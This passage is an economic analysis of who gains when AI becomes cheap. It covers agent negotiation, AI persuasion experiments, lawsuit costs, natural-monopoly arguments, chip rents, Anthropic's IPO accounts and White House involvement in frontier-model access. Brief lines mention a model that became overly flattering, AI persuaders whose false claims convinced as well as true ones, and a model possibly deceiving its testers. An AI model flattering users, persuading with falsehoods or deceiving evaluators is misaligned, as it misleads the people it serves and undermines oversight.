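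Which model a person had made a bigger difference. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and in two of them it randomly gave each person either its strongest model or a much smaller one. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. People represented by the weaker model rated their deals just as fair. This was a small pilot among the company's own staff, and the two models differed in quality, so it does not give a value for r. It does suggest that a person's skill at haggling may stop mattering when agents negotiate for them.

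*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites Imas and colleagues (2025), who found that results still varied substantially with the person the agent represented. This suggests that people would keep some of their old advantages even with identical agents. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), weaker agents do seem to lose predictably, but this may be no worse than existing inequality, since agents could also help people stand up to the online platforms that now have great power over them.

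### Persuasion and campaigns

Political campaigns have long paid for skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are still worth the money. Across four experiments, AI systems and human persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a persuader who might be human or AI, and then rated the proposal again.

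The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations, trailed AI by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while AI increased it by about 21 pence.

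AI seems to have beaten the debaters by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

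If every campaign can use such a system, a rich one no longer gains much by hiring the best persuaders. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI average. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that this could help small charities and activists against better-funded rivals. But money still buys more conversations, and they note that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

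Suppose one campaign has £100,000 and another has £10,000. The canvassers in the experiment earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33, and the campaigns could pay for roughly 3,000 and 300 of them. If AI can hold the same conversation for 10 pence, they can pay for 1 million and 100,000. The richer campaign can still pay for ten times as many. But if only 80,000 voters in the district are willing to talk, it no longer reaches more voters than the other campaign, because both can reach all 80,000.

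A campaign that has already talked to every voter might spend the rest of its money talking to them again. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Since the effect fades, a campaign that could afford to repeat the conversations just before polling day would have an advantage, unless voters stopped listening. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The participants were also paid for their attention, and few voters will talk to a campaign for 14 minutes without being paid.

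Each conversation in these experiments had only one persuader. Voters in a real election hear from both sides, and two equally good systems might largely cancel each other out. So although the results show that AI persuades better than people do, they don't measure how much a campaign gains by having more AI than its rival. Hackenburg and colleagues add that when both sides depend on the same AI, its supplier could tilt the contest by deciding which positions the system will argue for. The supplier would then gain influence even though the campaigns had equal access.

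### Lawsuits, lobbying and trading

Contests differ in how soon more thinking stops helping. A dispute over a tenant's deposit may involve one lease, some photographs and a few pages of law, so a cheap model might soon find everything worth saying for either side. In a patent case between two drug companies, a company can always search another old publication for evidence against its rival's claim, so a bigger budget could keep helping for much longer.

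The amount at stake also limits what a rich opponent will spend. Suppose r is 1 and the deposit is £1,000. If the tenant spends £250, the landlord's best reply is to spend £250 too, because each pound beyond that would raise his chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth less than £1 to him. A tenant who can find £250 therefore has an equal chance of winning, even against a billionaire. But if the landlord uses the same lease in 500 flats and the case would decide them all, he has £500,000 at stake and will spend far more. Cheap AI is most likely to help ordinary people in small disputes that matter equally to both sides, and least likely to help them against an organisation defending a general practice.

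A legislator can read only so much about each bill. If she stops after two pages, a lobbyist's twenty brilliant pages may be no better than two good ones. This limit would help a citizens' group compete with a rich lobby, but only on the bills the group had noticed. The lobby could have AI examine every clause of every bill for a profitable change, while the group could afford to watch only a few bills.

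Financial trading is close to the extreme where r is very large and a slight lead decides who wins. Two funds may read the same company announcement, but the one that understands it first buys at the old price, and the price has moved by the time the other acts. If AI becomes cheaper for both, both act faster, and the slightly slower fund is still too late. An ordinary saver can stay out of this race by holding shares for the long term.

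Rules can change r as well. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* examines whether, under a given institution, one side's lead raises or lowers what the trailing side gains from extra effort. A court that gives each side twenty pages and one hour prevents the richer side from winning by volume. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI lost its whole advantage over trained debaters when it had to write at their length and speed, which suggests that such limits could work. But a page limit does not limit how much thought goes into the pages, so the richer side could still spend more on choosing what to include.

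### What would settle it

Researchers could measure r for real work much as they did for board games. They could give two teams the same model and the same mock lawsuit, let one team use ten times as much compute, and ask experienced judges who did not know the budgets to decide the case. Rearranging the contest formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = r × ln(x / y).

If the richer team won 91 of 100 cases, r would be about 1. If it won 67, r would be about 0.3, and if it won only 55, r would be less than 0.1 and money would hardly matter. The researchers could then give both teams ten times as much compute and run the cases again. If the richer team's lead shrank, there would be a ceiling on how much compute helps in these cases, and further price cuts would make them fairer. If the lead stayed the same, price cuts would not help. A similar test for elections could have two AI persuaders argue opposite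 sides to the same voters, with one allowed more conversations.

Measuring the effect of skill requires repeating the Kenyan trial with current agents. The new trial would have to follow business owners' profits for at least a year, compare owners who had been doing well with those who had been doing badly, and include a period without AI to see what they had learned. Court records could provide a slower check on the laboratory results. If cheap AI makes lawsuits more equal, people without lawyers should start to win more often against companies, after researchers adjust for the weaker cases that people will bring when suing costs almost nothing.

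## Who earns the profit when intelligence is cheap

If a landlord and a tenant both use AI in a dispute, they both pay an AI supplier, whoever wins. The supplier can keep more of that money when fewer rivals offer an equally good product and when it pays less for chips and data centres.

### Why one company might end up serving everybody

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. A town needs only one set of water pipes, so a second company that laid its own would double the cost of the pipes without supplying more water. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly for a similar reason. Training a model is expensive and running it is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as the number of customers grows. A company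 with most of the customers can charge less than a newcomer and still make more money.

A second argument is that a popular product collects more conversations, which its developer can use to train a better model, which attracts more users. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania made both arguments about machine learning in 2022. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he and Ganesh Sitaraman extended the analysis to the whole industry. They found that many companies sell applications, but only a few control the chips, cloud computing and models those applications run on.

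Vipra and Korinek add that a leading developer could extend its power to the businesses that use its model. For example, the owner of the best model could sell its own legal software and charge rival software makers more for access. Since AI is useful in almost every industry, they think developers might eventually compete for the entire economy. But they apply the natural monopoly argument only to the most advanced models. They expect intense competition among slightly worse models, many of which anyone can download.

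### Why followers might keep prices down

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that leading AI developers won't be able to charge high prices for long, because competitors will match their models some months later at much lower cost. The paper calls this fast-following.

Their main reason is that extra training compute brings diminishing returns. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score. If a leader spends $1 billion and scores 90, a follower using the same methods can spend $100 million and score 80. Better training methods also reduce the cost of reaching a given level. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that this cost halves every eight months, which would reduce it to an eighth in two years. GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported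 training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that the $5 million left out the research behind the method. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that other companies can now copy what DeepSeek worked out.

They compare this to a railway boom in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months. The first company would have a monopoly for a while, but within a few years a rival could build a second line for a fraction of the price.

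Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data still matters much. Developers used to improve models mainly by training them on more human writing. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. A company can create good problems and good ways of marking them without having any users. Too much training on users' preferences can do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became too flattering. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could become important again if AI had to learn physical trades. For instance, a model might learn an electrician's work by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do.

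Their answer to the cost argument depends on the size of the market. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion, that running ChatGPT costs around $5 billion a year, and that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was more than $10 billion. After running costs, about $5 billion is left, which could pay for five such training runs. A market of that size could support several developers if prices stayed the same.

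If five companies sold identical models, each could gain customers by undercutting the others, and prices would fall until they barely covered running costs and nobody could pay for training. Several developers can survive only if each has something its rivals lack, such as a few months' lead or a product that some customers prefer. Goldstein and Salib think customers have such preferences, since one model may be better at code and another at mathematics.

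One company would still be cheaper than five, because four of the training runs would repeat the work of the first. Goldstein and Salib accept that this is wasteful but think competition produces innovation worth far more. Their argument gives a reason to think the duplication is affordable more than it refutes the natural monopoly claim. The duplication stays affordable only while revenue grows as fast as the cost of training. If the cost of a frontier model rose twentyfold and revenue only tenfold, the same arithmetic would leave room for two or three companies instead of five.

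### Enormous companies with small profits

Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies are vast but not very profitable. World output grows by 10 percent a year and reaches $672 trillion in 2045, about six times what it is now. Four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of the economy, and each has $10 trillion in annual revenue. Competition among them and from fast followers keeps their profit margins around 1 percent, roughly the same as those of American grocery stores. Each company therefore earns $100 billion a year in profit. Only the most successful technology companies earn that much today, but it is a smaller share of world output in 2045 than Google's profit is now. Investors have earned poor returns, and Goldstein and Salib think wealth might be more equally distributed as a result.

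They present this as one plausible scenario among many and say the companies in it would still be immensely powerful. A company with $10 trillion in revenue would have sales equal to about 1.5 percent of world output. It could decide which customers to serve and what its models would refuse to do, and changing either might not cost it much. Low profits would leave it less money for lobbying, but $100 billion a year would still be plenty. The scenario therefore answers the claim that AI companies will take all the wealth, but it doesn't address the concern that they will make too many of the decisions.

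It also leaves open who gets the rest of the money. If the AI companies' biggest customers are firms that have replaced their staff, the owners of those firms may keep most of the savings. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the gains might not reach ordinary people if there were a monopoly elsewhere in the supply chain. They leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis because those markets are older and other scholars have studied them more. They say both look considerably more concentrated than the market for models, but they do not predict whether this will last, since Google, AMD and Intel are trying to take business from Nvidia.

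This omission matters a great deal. Narechania and Sitaraman cite estimates that Nvidia had between 80 and 95 percent of the market for AI graphics chips. TSMC makes those chips, and only Samsung makes any that are similarly small and powerful. Both manufacturers need machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, for up to $200 million each. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing. These figures date from 2024 or earlier, but they show why Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open-weight models can solve the problem, since even a free model has to run on someone's chips. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, likewise warns that customers may have many models to choose from that all depend on the same few suppliers.

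### The profit goes to whatever is scarce

A simple example shows how competition between model developers could benefit chip owners instead of customers. Suppose that customers will buy Q units of AI work a day at a price of

P = 100 − Q/100

dollars per unit, and that each unit costs $2 to run. If the world has enough chips for only 4,000 units a day, the price rises to $60, because that is the price at which customers want exactly 4,000. Each unit then brings in $58 more than it costs to run, and the total rent is $232,000 a day. If there are enough chips for 9,800 units, the price has to fall to $2 before customers will buy them all, and the rent disappears.

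Now suppose that chips are scarce and many developers have equally good models. A developer that rents chips for $30 a unit and sells the work for $60 makes $28 after rent and running costs. Its rivals offer the chip owner $31, then $32, until the rent reaches $58. The developers then make no profit, and the chip owners collect the full $232,000. Customers still pay $60. Even an excellent free model would not lower that price, because there would still be too few chips to run it on.

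If customers will pay $10 more for each unit of work from one developer's better model, that developer can charge $70. It still needs to pay only about $58 for chips, because its rivals can't afford to offer more, and it keeps the extra $10 until another developer matches its model. Chip owners then earn rent from the chip shortage, while the leading developer earns rent from having the better model.

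In the opposite case, chips are plentiful but only one model is usable. Its developer would make the most money by selling 4,900 units at $51 rather than 9,800 at $2, which brings in $240,100 a day after running costs. That is only slightly more than the shortage earned the chip owners, who had not conspired to restrict supply. Customers pay far more than the $2 running cost in both cases, $51 under the monopoly and $60 under the shortage.

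More chips help customers only if supply grows faster than demand. If better models doubled what customers would pay for the first unit, so that P = 200 − Q/100, the price with capacity for 9,800 units would be $102 instead of $2. The chip owners' rent would rise from zero to $980,000 a day.

Investors would also build fewer chips if they expected the price to fall to $2, which covers the cost of running machines but not of buying them. If chips and buildings cost another $10 a day per unit of capacity, investors would stop at 8,800 units, where the price is $12. So competition can bring the price close to the full cost of supply, but the price falls to running cost only if investors have built too much.

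### When the scarce thing is work to do

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Luis Garicano (2025) asks what would happen if the shortage of compute ended. He treats the economy as a supply of problems that people would pay to have solved. Either compute or these problems may be the scarcer of the two.

Suppose solving a problem is worth $100 and an AI system solves 80 percent of the problems it attempts, so an attempt is worth $80 on average. If there are more problems than the chips can handle, the owners of the chips collect the $80. People still have work, because every problem a person solves saves some expensive compute. If there are more chips than problems, some chips stand idle, compute earns nothing, and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs. The $80 then goes to whoever owns the problem, such as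 a hospital with patients to diagnose or an insurer with claims to handle.

This second result assumes that AI can do the work alone. If each job still needs a person to judge the output, take responsibility or do something physical, people are the scarce resource and all the income goes to them. Garicano's example is radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training as radiologists, and by the following year AI was beating radiologists on some tests. Yet Garicano reported in 2025 that demand for radiologists and their wages had never been higher, because difficult cases and legal liability kept a person involved in each job.

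Businesses can also create new problems for AI to work on, but someone has to specify the job, supply the data and check the answer. If that costs $30 for an attempt worth $80, businesses profit from creating work until they have used up the spare compute, and chip owners then earn the remaining $50 per attempt. If it costs $90, businesses create no new work, some machines stay idle, and chip owners earn almost nothing for running the existing work.

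Garicano's model does not distinguish AI developers from chip owners, so it can't show how they would divide the money. It does show that cheap compute doesn't necessarily spread the gains widely. If AI works alone and new work is expensive to create, the gains go to established companies that already have the customers. These companies may be quite different from the ones critics of AI monopolies have in mind.

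### What customers pay

Token prices have fallen quickly. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and, within eight months, $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. One would not expect a secure monopoly to cut its price eightfold while improving its product.

The price of a completed task may have fallen much less than the price per token. If an agent uses 20 times as many tokens for a job as an older model used to answer one question, a customer who pays an eighth as much per token still pays 2.5 times as much in total. Customers also seem to be buying much more. Anthropic's prospectus reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900 percent. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) explains that customers who spent $100 a year earlier were now spending about $900,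 even after counting those who had left. Bills have therefore grown despite lower token prices, but this does not show that customers are overpaying, since they may be getting far more than nine times as much work done.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. The filings give outsiders their best view so far of how a frontier developer spends its money. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that in the second quarter the company took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion, or 48% of revenue, on compute. At the end of 2025, it was spending more on compute than it took in.

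Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, about 8 percent of revenue. In the third quarter, revenue rose to $16.96 billion but the company made an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half is a poor measure of the business's performance, because most of it is an accounting charge. The charge arose because the company had become more valuable, which increased what it owed to investors who could exchange their loans for shares.

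These thin margins could support either side of the monopoly dispute. They may show that competition prevents Anthropic from charging much more than its costs. But the compute bill includes training future models as well as running current ones. A company might earn $50 on every $100 of sales after running costs, spend $45 of it on the next model and report a profit of $5. Goldstein and Salib think that investment in research and growth explains most of frontier developers' losses. If a company could cut that spending and keep its customers, its business would be very profitable despite the thin margin. If its customers would leave within months, it must keep spending to compete, and most of the money goes to suppliers of chips, data centres and research.

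Those suppliers have secured their income far in advance. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic will pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage". By November Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion on buying and leasing, almost entirely to secure computing power and the facilities that house it. It has to pay $69.8 billion of that in the first twelve months. In the example above, a developer that had agreed to pay $58 for chips when its work sold for $60 would lose $30 a unit if the price fell to $30. The chip owner would still receive $58 while the contract lasted and the developer could pay. A glut of compute might therefore hurt model developers before it hurt their suppliers.

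OpenAI's accounts for 2025 have a similar pattern. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of the audited figures, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. A cloud company can therefore receive more from a developer than the developer receives from its customers, though not all of that money is rent, because Microsoft has to buy chips and electricity.

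The suppliers also own parts of the developers. Amazon has nearly 15 percent of Anthropic's shares and Google about 13 percent, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it. Amazon and Google therefore profit from selling computing power if chips stay scarce, and from their shares if Anthropic's models earn large economic rents instead.

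Investors seem to expect somebody to earn those rents. On Anthropic's first day of trading, the stock market valued it at nearly $1.8 trillion. If shareholders eventually want yearly profits of 4 percent of that, the company has to earn about $72 billion a year. At the 1 percent margin in Goldstein and Salib's scenario, that would take about $7.2 trillion in revenue. On October 31 its revenue was running at $81 billion a year. Buyers of the shares are therefore betting on wide margins, enormous growth or both. They may be wrong. Mint reports that Goldman Sachs does not expect the company to generate more cash than it spends over a full year until 2030.

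Buying shares in Anthropic does not bring much control over it. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Millions of people could receive part of Anthropic's profits through their pension funds without gaining any more say in what it does.

### How secure the lead is

The lead in AI has changed hands often so far, whereas a natural monopolist should become harder to displace over time. Goldstein and Salib count four companies that could plausibly claim to have had the best model at some point in the past two to three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They add that two startups overtook Google, which looked like the obvious winner in 2017, when it had plenty of money and computers and had just invented the design behind modern language models.

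Customers also don't all move to whichever model is best. Zvi thinks Anthropic had a poor third quarter in 2026, when people disliked several of its models and OpenAI's were impressive. Its revenue still grew by about 47 percent that quarter. If a developer can fall behind and still grow that fast, the market is not yet winner-take-all. Rapid growth may also hide competition that would become obvious if demand levelled off.

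All four companies are American and have access to huge capital, so the fact that the lead often changes hands among them does not show that a newcomer could join them. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This fits Vipra and Korinek's prediction of a concentrated frontier with lively competition behind it, except that the frontier has several companies rather than one.

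### How far behind the free models are

Goldstein and Salib's case depends on followers staying close to the frontier. Suppose a new frontier model can do work worth $1 billion a month that no open-weight model can do, and its developer captures all of that value until an open-weight model catches up. If the model cost $3 billion to develop, a four-month lead brings a profit of $1 billion and a nine-month lead brings $6 billion, so a lead a little over twice as long brings six times the profit.

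Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind the American frontier vary. In September 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind and found them far cheaper to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. 80,000 Hours puts China's best models, most of which are open-weight, about six and a half months behind. The highest recent figure, nine months, is a projection in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of what might happen if Chinese developers lose access to rented American chips and to the answers of American models, and nobody has measured a gap that large.

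The most recent measurement points the other way. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when it came out. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The best open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model is released, so an estimate made just before a release will show a much longer lag than one made just after.

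The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. Raschka used a fixed version of Artificial Analysis's index to compare models from different years. On the current index, which has added measures such as how often a model makes things up, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. Open models may be close to the frontier on older tests but further behind on the qualities that businesses now pay for. Both methods also compare only models that the public can use, and a developer may have a stronger one that it has not released.

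A lag in months means more when AI is improving quickly. Suppose that the length of task a leading model can complete, measured by how long it would take a person, doubles every four months. A follower that is m months behind can then complete tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(m/4).

If the best closed model could handle a task that takes a person 16 hours, an open model four months behind could handle one that takes 8 hours, or half as long. An open model nine months behind could handle one that takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is shorter by a factor of about 4.8.

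ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. They follow by training on the answers of American models (distillation), copying methods that American developers have already shown to work, and buying similar training problems for less.

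| Estimate | Lag | Leader's tasks are longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days | 1.7 |
| Chinese open-weight models in September 2026 (Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware) | 4 months | 2 |
| China's best models (80,000 Hours) | 6.5 months | 3.1 |
| Projection if access to chips and model answers tightens (Tom's Hardware) | 9 months | 4.8 |
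| Chinese models if they could not follow American ones (ChinaTalk) | 13 to 14 months | 9.5 to 11.3 |

The factors in the table are based on a doubling time of four months. If automated research shortened that to two months, a four-month lag would mean a factor of 4 instead of 2.

ChinaTalk's estimate weakens Goldstein and Salib's claim that fast-following will probably continue indefinitely, because about half of the followers' progress in catching up may depend on access that leading developers and the American government can restrict. Goldstein and Salib base their claim on the diminishing returns to compute and the falling cost of training, which no company controls. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide the reasoning that their models produce before an answer. The American government has also tightened its rules on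 renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. These rules have left some customers short of computing capacity and, according to Tom's Hardware, created spare capacity in the region.

Followers also have to keep publishing their models. 80,000 Hours notes that it is very hard to make money from something anyone can download free. Alibaba, which has released many open-weight models, kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed. By late 2026, Google had not released a new series of its open Gemma models since April. Other companies, including Amazon and the American startup Thinking Machines, are starting to publish models. A company that rents out computers, as Amazon does, has a good reason to give models away, because its customers need somewhere to run them. These free models would keep model developers' prices down and send more business to the owners of compute.

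### Numbers that would decide between the explanations

If model developers reported the cost of running each model separately from the cost of training the next one, researchers could track the margin on a single model before and after an open-weight model matched it. If Goldstein and Salib are right, the margin should shrink sharply within months of the match. If it stays wide, customers are paying for something the open model lacks, such as reliability or a product that is hard to replace. In a natural monopoly, one developer's share of revenue should also grow, and prices should stop falling as rivals give up.

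The rental price of chips would show whether compute is the scarce resource. Researchers could track the hourly rent for a particular chip against the cost of powering, maintaining and replacing it. If the rent stayed far above those costs while developers' margins remained thin, competition between AI models would mainly be enriching the owners of compute. If the rent fell close to the cost of electricity, there would be a glut of compute, and in Garicano's model profits would then move to companies with customers, or to workers if AI still needed them.

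Token prices can fall while customers' bills rise, so customers' gains need a separate measure. Every three months, a research group could pay for the same few hundred real jobs, such as checking a contract or fixing a bug, and record the lowest price for completing each one to a fixed standard with closed models and with open-weight models. The difference between the two prices would show how much customers pay for the closed models' lead on each job, and whether that premium disappears as quickly as the open-weight models' lag in test scores suggests.

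## Who decides who may use the strongest models

The price of AI matters only to customers the supplier is willing to serve. A regulated electricity company generally has to connect anyone in its area who pays the published rate, including businesses that compete with its own. AI developers have no such duty. They decide whether to sell a model at all, who may use it and which requests it will refuse. In 2026 they used all these powers over their strongest models, and the US government reportedly began to take part in the decisions.

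### What developers held back in 2026

In April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit weaknesses in critical software. It gave the model only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. In June it released a different version without the cybersecurity capabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New Models*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that month that Mythos Preview had revealed a danger to banks, infrastructure and national security.

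Other developers also restricted their models. OpenAI has a programme called Daybreak, which is similar to Glasswing. In September OpenAI restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, and it withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon a limited release. But Google has since released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source that mixes news with mockery of Anthropic.

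On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He wanted time to better protect the model's files and make its behaviour more reliable. Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and The Business Times' *Beyond our control* also reports a delayed release.

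Delaying training and delaying release have opposite effects on everyone outside the company. If a developer postpones training, nobody has the new model, and rivals get time to catch up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. If the developer instead finishes a model and postpones its release, its own staff may be able to use the model while customers can't.

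### How far ahead the insiders are

Insiders here are the developer's staff, its chosen partners, and any officials who can use a model before the public or with fewer restrictions. Mythos Preview gave Anthropic's partners a head start of about two months. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every four months, a two-month head start lets insiders delegate tasks about 1.4 times as long as the public can. That hardly matters to someone who wants help with a tax form, but it matters a great deal to a bank without early access if banks that have it are already repairing weaknesses it doesn't know it shares.

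The developer's own staff can use a new model even earlier than the partners. Anthropic now makes its researchers wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to improve future ones, though they may use it for safety work immediately.

If a developer never releases a model, the public may not know how much stronger that model is than the ones available to it. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful* relays a report by the news site Axios, which claims more than two dozen sources. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios they were worried about their companies' unreleased models. Some were debating whether the public should ever get them, and others wanted development to stop. The account gives no test scores, and the employees' alarm doesn't show how much more work the models can do, because a model might also alarm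 them by deceiving its testers.

People who use the same model may get different help from it. A security engineer at an approved bank might ask whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in a piece of free software, and receive a working test. The volunteer who maintains that software might ask the same question from an ordinary account and be refused. Both pay the same price per token, and the model has the same score in a public ranking for both of them, so the ranking doesn't show what can be a large difference in what each is able to do.

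The release dates and scores of public models are on record, but outsiders know the strength of the unreleased models only from what employees and executives say, and those people may have reasons to exaggerate or understate it.

### The White House joins in

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of AI. It asked developers to give the government access to their models voluntarily and did not require official approval for a release. But on July 17, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, under a programme called Gold Eagle (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The White House said that participation was voluntary.

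Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for such an important change. But CNBC's sources and the White House could both be partly right. A company that sells to the government, or needs its permission for a merger, may comply with a request it could legally refuse.

If official approval works as a veto, the White House and the developer must both agree before a customer gets access, though Constantin's headline says that the White House decides and the developers don't. The veto limits the developer's power without giving any of it to customers. Suppose a developer proposes 100 partners and officials reject 20. The other 80 get access, but a hospital that the developer never proposed gets nothing from the government's involvement. It has no published rule to cite and no formal decision to appeal.

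A developer can also try to limit what the state does. Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department was over the company's limits on military use of its models. Both outcomes of such a dispute are uncomfortable, because either a private company decides what an elected government's armed forces may do, or the company's limits last only as long as the government accepts them. A government with several suppliers can also buy from a company with fewer objections, so one developer's refusal restrains an army only if the others refuse too.

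In September the White House and the leading AI companies reached an accord in which the companies promised to "self-police", as Tom's Hardware puts it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the accord recommended steps similar to Anthropic's earlier decision to let independent evaluators work inside the company. He still wants a law, because a single company that breaks its promise could endanger the public.

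### What Amodei asked for on November 30

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law under which developers would assess the risks of each frontier model, government agencies or licensed testers would test it, and independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, and it would tie progress in ability to progress in safeguards.

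Amodei had already said in June that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of dangerous models, comparing AI to cars, aircraft and medicines. The November proposal would also explicitly let the government block training and use inside the company, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

Banning a developer from using a model internally, as well as from selling it, makes a large difference to the concentration of power. Suppose a new model can do the work of 1,000 good engineers, and officials forbid its sale because it is also good at breaking into computers. If the developer may still use the model internally, it has 1,000 extra engineers and its competitors and customers have none, so a ban meant to protect the public has given the developer a monopoly. Banning internal use too would remove that advantage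 but would be much harder to enforce, because officials can see a product on sale but can't easily see what a company runs on its own machines.

Mandatory testing may achieve little if the tester can't block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, must evaluate each model before release but can't stop it, and the developer can go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. If CAISI can finish two evaluations a month and developers submit five models, three can reach the market without a completed evaluation and without any developer breaking a rule. The Institute concludes that the requirement is effective only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might work faster and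 more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

The proposed limit on self-improvement would make everyone wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Suppose a developer would otherwise produce a new model every 120 days and could not start work on each one without help from the one before. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by about 12 percent, to 134 days, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it by 75 percent, to 210 days. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with an older model while they waited.

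A general slowdown would bring the leaders' abilities closer to everyone else's. When the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, a developer six months ahead can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as its follower can. If the law slowed progress so that doubling took eight months, the ratio would fall to about 1.7. But Amodei also wants to stop exports of chips to China, block Chinese companies from using data centres remotely, and stop them from training on American models' answers. If these measures doubled the followers' lag to twelve months, the ratio would return to 2.8, cancelling the slowdown's effect on the gap. This would affect people well beyond China, because the best freely downloadable models now come from there.

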